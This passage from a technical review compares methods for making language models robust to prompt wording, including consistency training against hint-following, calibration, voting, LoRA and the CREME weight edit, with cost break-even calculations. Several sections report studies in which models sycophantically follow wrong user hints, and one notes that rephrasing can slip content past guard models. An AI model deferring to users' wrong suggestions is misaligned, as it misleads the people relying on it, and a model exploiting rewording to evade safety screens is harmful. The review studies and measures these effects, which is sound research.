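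They explain why their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues by noting that ordinary models are rarely sycophantic on clean prompts, while their altered models often were, so training copied the sycophancy. This explanation is plausible in general but doesn't fit their own example very well, because the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and gives the model no opinion to agree with.

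The risk seems smaller for instruction-tuned models. Across the consistency methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterwards. As a safeguard, Irpan and colleagues discard training prompts on which the model already behaves badly without the cue.

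A model can also become consistently wrong without being sycophantic. Llama3.2-1B wrongly picks the whispering couple when the prompt uses the wording "because... Choose between:". If a user adds "I think it was the tall person", BCT would train the model to keep choosing the couple and ignore the correct hint.

### Which cues should a model ignore?

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether models still follow correct hints after training. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data with four methods: BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching. All four made the models follow wrong hints less often.

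One comparison used questions that a model got wrong without a hint. Some hints named the correct answer, and others named a different wrong answer. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both kinds far less often, and the drop for correct hints was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. The models had learned to give hints less weight in general, without learning to tell correct hints from wrong ones.

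Some of this comes directly from the training targets. Of the 1,213 training hints, 239 named the correct answer, but Gemma's own answers disagreed with 144 of these and Llama's with 114. In these cases, BCT trained the model to reject a correct hint. Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT targets that take the hint's correctness into account, but these mostly weakened the whole effect.

Whether this is a fault depends on how often users are right. Suppose a model gives the tall person a probability of 40%, and a user who is right on 75% of such questions suggests the tall person. If the user's errors are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule gives

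$$\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.75}{0.25}=2$$

so the probability should rise to 67%, and the answer should change. In the training data, by contrast, only 20% of hints were right, which is slightly worse than guessing among four options. Ignoring hints was a good policy for those questions, but it may be a bad one for real users who know their subject.

Even a knowledgeable user's hint may still be worth ignoring, because users often ask to get a second opinion. If the model mixes their view into its answer, they may take its agreement as independent confirmation. A model could avoid this by giving its own answer first and then discussing the user's.

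This argument doesn't apply to reasons and evidence. In the movie-screen question, the model should take "the couple stood up to leave" into account because it adds information, unlike "I think it was the couple." Gupta and colleagues cite studies in which training only to resist persuasion made a model worse at accepting useful persuasion, and suppressing sycophancy made models worse at changing an answer for good reasons. Some requests should also get different answers depending on who asks. Pres and colleagues allow for this by letting the required relation depend on users' own stated preferences.

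The position of the hint also matters, though it should not. Gupta and colleagues put every training hint before the question. When they moved the hint to the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching reduced the tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth, and BCT made Llama slightly more likely to follow them than before training. Llama trained with rate matching was the main exception. Gemma also seemed robust after rate matching, but mostly because it had become biased toward answering D, which made it less likely to follow hints for other letters. It answered D on 54% of questions without hints.

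The effect probably fades because training leaves the underlying mechanism in place. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that carry hints to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to their values on the clean prompt, which corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

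## Which approach does better on robustness and cost?

Most studies of prompt brittleness test either inference-time or training-time methods, and each study uses its own models and tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues tested both kinds of method in the same way, which makes theirs the most useful single comparison, although it covers only changes in prompt format.

### Five methods on the same tasks

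They chose 52 tasks from Natural Instructions, a public collection of tasks with human-written instructions. In 33 of them the model classifies a text, and the other 19 are multiple-choice. The eight open models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Each task appeared in ten formats, which differed in casing, separators, spacing and option labels. For example, one format would begin the movie-screen question with "Question:" and label its options "A)" and "B)", while another would use "QUESTION-", "1." and "2.".

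The baseline was few-shot prompting with two solved examples in the same format as the question. Seleznyov and colleagues compared it with five methods:

- Batch Calibration subtracts the average log probability of each label.
- A template ensemble averages the answer probabilities over five formats.
- Sensitivity-aware decoding replaces 15% of the input tokens with random ones, several times over, and penalises answers whose probability changes a lot.
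- LoRA with varied formats trains on up to 1,000 labelled examples from each of the 52 tasks.
- LoRA with a consistency loss adds PPCL's penalty to this training.

For each model, they tested whether a method's spread over the 52 tasks was significantly lower than few-shot prompting's. The table also gives each method's average rank (1 is best) on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well predicted and true classes agree. A method that always chooses the most common class scores zero on it.

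| Method | Models with lower spread | Accuracy against few-shot | Rank, even classes | Rank, one class at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | – | – | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Batch Calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher on all eight models | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Template ensemble | 4 of 8 | Lower | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| LoRA, varied formats | 1 of 8 | Much higher | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Sensitivity-aware decoding ranked last in both settings, at 4.3 and 4.0, despite needing several model runs per question. Adding the consistency loss to LoRA increased the spread and lowered accuracy on every model for which the paper shows results.

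LoRA did surprisingly poorly on spread. It beat few-shot prompting on one model, lost on another and tied on six, even though it was trained on varied formats of the same tasks. But the comparison doesn't include LoRA trained on a single format, so we can't tell how much the variety helped. The varied formats may have prevented the damage that *PAFT* found after training on a single prompt, without improving on the original model.

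The template ensemble lost accuracy because the model sometimes did badly in one of the five formats, and that format pulled down the average.

When one class made up 90% of the data, Batch Calibration's average rank fell below that of plain few-shot prompting. LoRA, which had been trained on balanced data, also did worse on imbalanced data but still ranked first.

LoRA depends on training data from the right tasks. When Seleznyov and colleagues trained it on about 50,000 short-answer examples from Open Hermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions, accuracy on the 52 tasks fell below the few-shot baseline. New combinations of familiar separators and labels did little harm. The researchers suggest that LoRA had added too little robustness for these harder formats to reduce it.

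### Generated answers and newer models

The models were much more sensitive to format when they generated an answer than when they ranked the listed options. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats was 16 points with generated answers and 1.5 with ranking. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 5.5 and 3 points. After some tidying, a generated answer had to match the expected text exactly, so part of the difference may come from the rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise.

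Seleznyov and colleagues recommend ranking where possible, which limits their advice to tasks with a fixed set of answers.

They also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks. For these models, they took a majority vote over the formats instead of averaging, which needs answer probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy, few-shot | Spread, few-shot | Accuracy, vote | Spread, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
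| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points | 74.2% | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points | 62.5% | 1.8 points |

Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The spread was already small on average, though it reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. OpenAI and DeepSeek have since released newer models, so these figures are better evidence about the method than about current systems. Developers would do well to measure the spread on their own task before paying for voting.

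Seleznyov and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to voting instead of averaging. This is likely part of the explanation, but the models also changed. A fair test would apply both methods to the same answers from the same model.

### Repair, training and editing for code

A test on computer code gave a different winner. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, proposed CREME, which changes one weight matrix in the model. It needs only a clean prompt and a damaged copy:

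1. CREME replaces the damaged prompt's hidden states with the clean prompt's at one layer, has the model write the program, and runs it against test cases. It repeats this for every layer and selects the one where the swap restores the most correct programs.
2. It then adjusts the output matrix of that layer's feed-forward block, in at most 20 steps, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{MSE}(h_{\text{damaged}},h_{\text{clean}})+0.1\cdot\text{MSE}(h_{\text{clean, edited}},h_{\text{clean}})$$

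MSE is the mean squared difference between two sets of hidden states. The first term moves the damaged prompt's states towards the clean prompt's original ones. The second keeps the clean prompt's states from moving.

Liu and colleagues compared CREME with iterative self-denoising and with LoRA training that aligns hidden states. They also adapted two editing methods for the comparison, ROME, designed to change single facts, and DINM, designed to reduce toxic output. They tested CodeLlama-7b and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on programming problems from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. The table shows the share of programs that passed all their tests, averaged over two kinds of damaged prompt, one with both missing letters and keyboard typos and the other with missing prepositions.

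| Treatment | CodeLlama, both benchmarks | Qwen, HumanEval | Qwen, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 65% | 68% | 77% |
| Damaged prompt, no treatment | 19% | 27% | 28% |
| Self-denoising | 7% | 10% | 47% |
| LoRA alignment | 31% | 29% | 45% |
| ROME | 20% | 35% | 42% |
| DINM | 25% | 17% | 40% |
| CREME | 32% | 39% | 47% |

Self-denoising did as well as CREME for Qwen on MBPP and was harmful everywhere else. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. CodeLlama had no instruction tuning, so it may not have understood the request to repair a prompt. HumanEval's prompts are also more than twice as long as MBPP's, which gives a rewrite more chances to change the meaning. The results fit both, since CodeLlama failed even on the short prompts and Qwen failed only on the long ones. HumanEval's prompts also contain code, and a rewrite that changes a function's name could make a correct program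 fail its tests. Agrawal and colleagues, who had good results with self-denoising, gave the model a list of words not to change.

CREME's lead over LoRA is less informative than it looks, because the test appears to give every method only one pair of prompts to learn from. CREME is designed to work that way, but one pair is very little training data for LoRA.

The gains may also be overestimated, because Liu and colleagues kept only prompts where damage had lowered the pass rate by at least 30 points. The models' programs varied randomly between attempts, so a few of those drops were probably due to chance and would have shrunk on a second attempt without any treatment.

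Across 20 kinds of prompt damage, CREME recovered 30% of the lost performance on average, but only 16% for rephrased sentences. Accuracy on clean prompts changed by less than a point. Each edit to the model targeted one kind of damage, and the researchers tested it on other prompts damaged in the same way. Real users make all these kinds of mistakes, and it is unclear whether 20 such edits would interfere with each other in one model.

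### Why the studies disagree

Four comparisons of robustness methods have four different winners.

| Study | Change to the prompt | Score | Relation of training to test | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seleznyov and colleagues | Separators, casing, option labels | Accuracy with fixed answers | Same tasks | Batch Calibration on spread, LoRA on accuracy |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Typos and substituted words in the instruction | Accuracy with two possible answers | Same kinds of damage, other datasets | Fine-tuned self-denoising |
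| Liu and colleagues | Typos and missing words | Test cases for programs | Same kind of damage, other problems | CREME |
| Sadrieh and Štefánik | New templates | Overlap of generated text with the answer | New tasks | Training on several templates |

The kind of perturbation explains much of the difference between methods. An unusual separator may push every answer in a task towards the same label, which Batch Calibration can correct but self-denoising probably can't. Self-denoising can correct for a misspelt word, which Batch Calibration probably can't do.

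Sadrieh and Štefánik point out that the comparisons by Seleznyov and colleagues and by Agrawal and colleagues tested only local changes. Their study tested full paraphrases, but the only inference-time method it included was worked examples in the prompt. None of the four studies therefore compares calibration, voting, repair and multi-template training on full paraphrases, as most developers would want.

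The comparison also depends on how answers are scored. Sadrieh found that training methods differ less when models rank listed options than when they write their own answers, so a test that ranks options can show only a small benefit from training.

The third cause is the distance between training and test tasks. In the study by Seleznyov and colleagues, this distance determined whether LoRA ranked first or did worse than plain prompting. Sadrieh's results on local variance show the same pattern.

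The studies also started from different models. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained base models, which can gain a lot just by learning to answer in the expected format. Seleznyov and colleagues applied LoRA to instruction-tuned models, which had less to learn about answer format.

### What each method costs

The next table separates one-time, per-task and per-query costs. A large one-time or per-task cost may become negligible when spread over enough queries.

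| Method | One-off cost | Cost per task | Extra cost per query | Access needed | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | None | Three short calls per prompt | Almost none | Answer probabilities | Estimate the bias again |
| Batch Calibration | None | About ten unlabelled inputs | Almost none | Answer probabilities | Estimate the bias again |
| Prompt search | None | Labelled examples and thousands of calls, sometimes 100,000 | None, or a longer prompt | Text output | Test the old prompt and perhaps search again |
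| Repair of a fixed instruction | None | One to five calls | None | Text output | Test the stored instruction |
| Repair of each user's prompt | None | None | At least one call | Text output | Test the repair request |
| Vote over five templates | None | Writing and checking the templates | Four calls | Text output | Test the templates |
| Training on several templates | 24 to 40 GPU-hours for 8 billion parameters | None for familiar tasks, perhaps new training for others | None | Weights or a training service | Train again |
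| CREME | None | One pair of prompts and up to 20 steps for each kind of damage | None | Weights and hidden states | Find the layer and edit again |

The training figure comes from Sadrieh's thesis, where the larger models needed four H100 processors for six to ten hours. Training for a few tasks can take less compute. In the study by Seleznyov and colleagues, each training or evaluation run took 1 to 24 hours on a single A100, an older processor.

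The table only partly supports Sadrieh's complaint about the costs of inference-time methods, because only voting and repairing users' prompts add calls to every query. Voting's five calls can run at the same time, so the delay doesn't have to grow as much as the bill. Repairing a prompt adds only one call, but the model can't start answering until that call has finished.

A user's access to the model can limit which methods are possible, regardless of cost. Seleznyov and colleagues note that even when a provider offers training as a service, customers have little control over the training method and its settings. That would generally rule out special batch schedules, extra losses and edits to a single layer.

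### When training pays for itself

Sadrieh and Štefánik say that the choice between training and worked examples in the prompt depends partly on how many queries the developer expects. The same reasoning applies to training and voting. Let *T* be the GPU-hours that training takes, *c* the number of calls one GPU can serve in an hour, and *k* the number of templates in the vote. Voting adds *k* − 1 calls to each query, so the two cost the same after

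$$N=\frac{T\,c}{k-1}$$

queries. Suppose training takes 40 GPU-hours, the vote uses five templates, and a GPU serves 10,000 calls an hour. The last number is an assumption and varies widely with the model and the length of the answers. Each query then needs four extra calls, or 0.0004 GPU-hours, and training pays for itself after 40/0.0004 = 100,000 queries. A busy service could pass that in a day, while a small company's internal tool might never reach it.

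The result changes a lot with the inputs. Each row below changes one thing in the example.

| Change | Queries before training pays |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 |
| Training takes one GPU-hour | 2,500 |
| The developer needs five full training runs to find good settings | 500,000 |
| Long answers limit a GPU to 1,000 calls an hour | 10,000 |
| Voting adds only one call on average | 400,000 |
| Calibration or a stored repair replaces voting | Never, on computing cost alone |

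The query count also restarts whenever the developer moves to a new base model. A company that changes models every six months would need about 550 queries a day to reach 100,000 before the next change. These figures exclude the labour of collecting training examples, writing templates and checking results, which may well cost more than 40 GPU-hours.

### Does training give equal robustness?

The calculation assumes that training makes the model as robust as voting does, but it did not in the study by Seleznyov and colleagues, which tested both. Combining five formats lowered the spread on four models, while LoRA lowered it on one. But LoRA was far more accurate. A developer with labelled examples from the right task might train for that reason alone, and could then vary the formats at little extra cost.

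The assumption looks doubtful for new tasks. After the full training in Sadrieh's thesis, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model. A developer who stopped voting after such training would still have a system that is sensitive to prompt wording.

Training on several templates is more promising on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones, because it cut local variance on familiar tasks by up to three quarters. Sadrieh didn't test voting on the same questions, so we don't know which method would have done better.

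Voting doesn't remove brittleness either, as GPT-4.1 kept more than half of its spread. Combining more rewordings of a prompt helps up to a point. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) combined one, three, five and ten rewordings of a prompt for sorting questions into types, using GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Average agreement reached 0.95 out of 1 with ten rewordings, and the improvement was levelling off. The paper warns that more consistent labels aren't necessarily more correct.

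On recent models, voting may add little accuracy. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on legal documents, with each vote taken over three answers. On 30 items, voting over repeats of one prompt changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.4 points. Voting over three different conditions changed it by between +0.2 and +1.1 points, at three times the cost of a single call. On another 93 items, some models became less accurate, one by a full point. These results come from small samples and measure only accuracy, so voting might still have made the answers more consistent.

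A developer can estimate the possible gain in accuracy before paying for a vote. Suppose a model gets a particular question right with probability *q*, independently on each call. A majority of three calls is right with probability $3q^2-2q^3$, so the gain over one call is

$$3q^2-2q^3-q=q(1-q)(2q-1)\le q(1-q)$$

Averaged over all questions, $q(1-q)$ equals the accuracy of one call minus the share of questions that two separate calls both get right. If one call is right on 80% of questions and two calls are both right on 79%, a vote of three can add at most one point, because the calls nearly always succeed or fail together. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses the same two quantities to calculate the tightest possible limits on the vote's accuracy for any number of calls. The calculation also applies to voting over wordings if the system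 picks each template at random from a pool.

### Using both kinds together

Training and voting can be combined. If training makes the model's answers agree more often across templates, a vote over fewer templates may be enough. In the running example, going from five templates to three saves two calls per query, which would offset the training after 200,000 queries, provided the trained model with three templates is as robust as the original with five. Seleznyov and colleagues tested each method on its own, so their results don't show how often this condition holds.

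A system can also save calls by taking the full vote only for some inputs. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied language models that grade the output of other models, which takes many repetitive calls. They gave five models five equivalent wordings of each grading instruction and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when a model received the same prompt five times. With reworded prompts, it averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table, though the text reports a drop to 0.24. Human graders who received the same rewordings reached 0.80.

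Combining the five prompts made the grades more reliable but multiplied the cost by five. The selective version costs about twice as much as a single prompt and keeps 86% of the full method's robustness. It matches the row in the break-even example where voting adds one call on average, so training needs four times as many queries to recover its cost. The saving matters most to customers of closed models, who often can't train at all.

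Another combination, used in Flip-Flop Consistency, takes the votes during training. The developer makes several model calls per training question, and afterwards each user query takes only one. Agrawal and colleagues' fine-tuned self-denoising combines training with repair.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested two methods together on guard models, which screen text for unsafe content. A guard model is easy to get around if rewording a message changes its verdict. The paper first trained the models, without labelled data, to judge paraphrases consistently. It then applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant so that its stated confidence better matches its accuracy. The combination gave the best overall results.

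Temperature scaling alone can't do much for consistency. It divides both labels' scores by the same number, which never changes which label scores higher, so every verdict stays the same with a 50% cut-off. It can help when a system uses a different cut-off, for example to act only on confident verdicts and send the rest to a person. But it needs labelled examples, which the consistency training does not.
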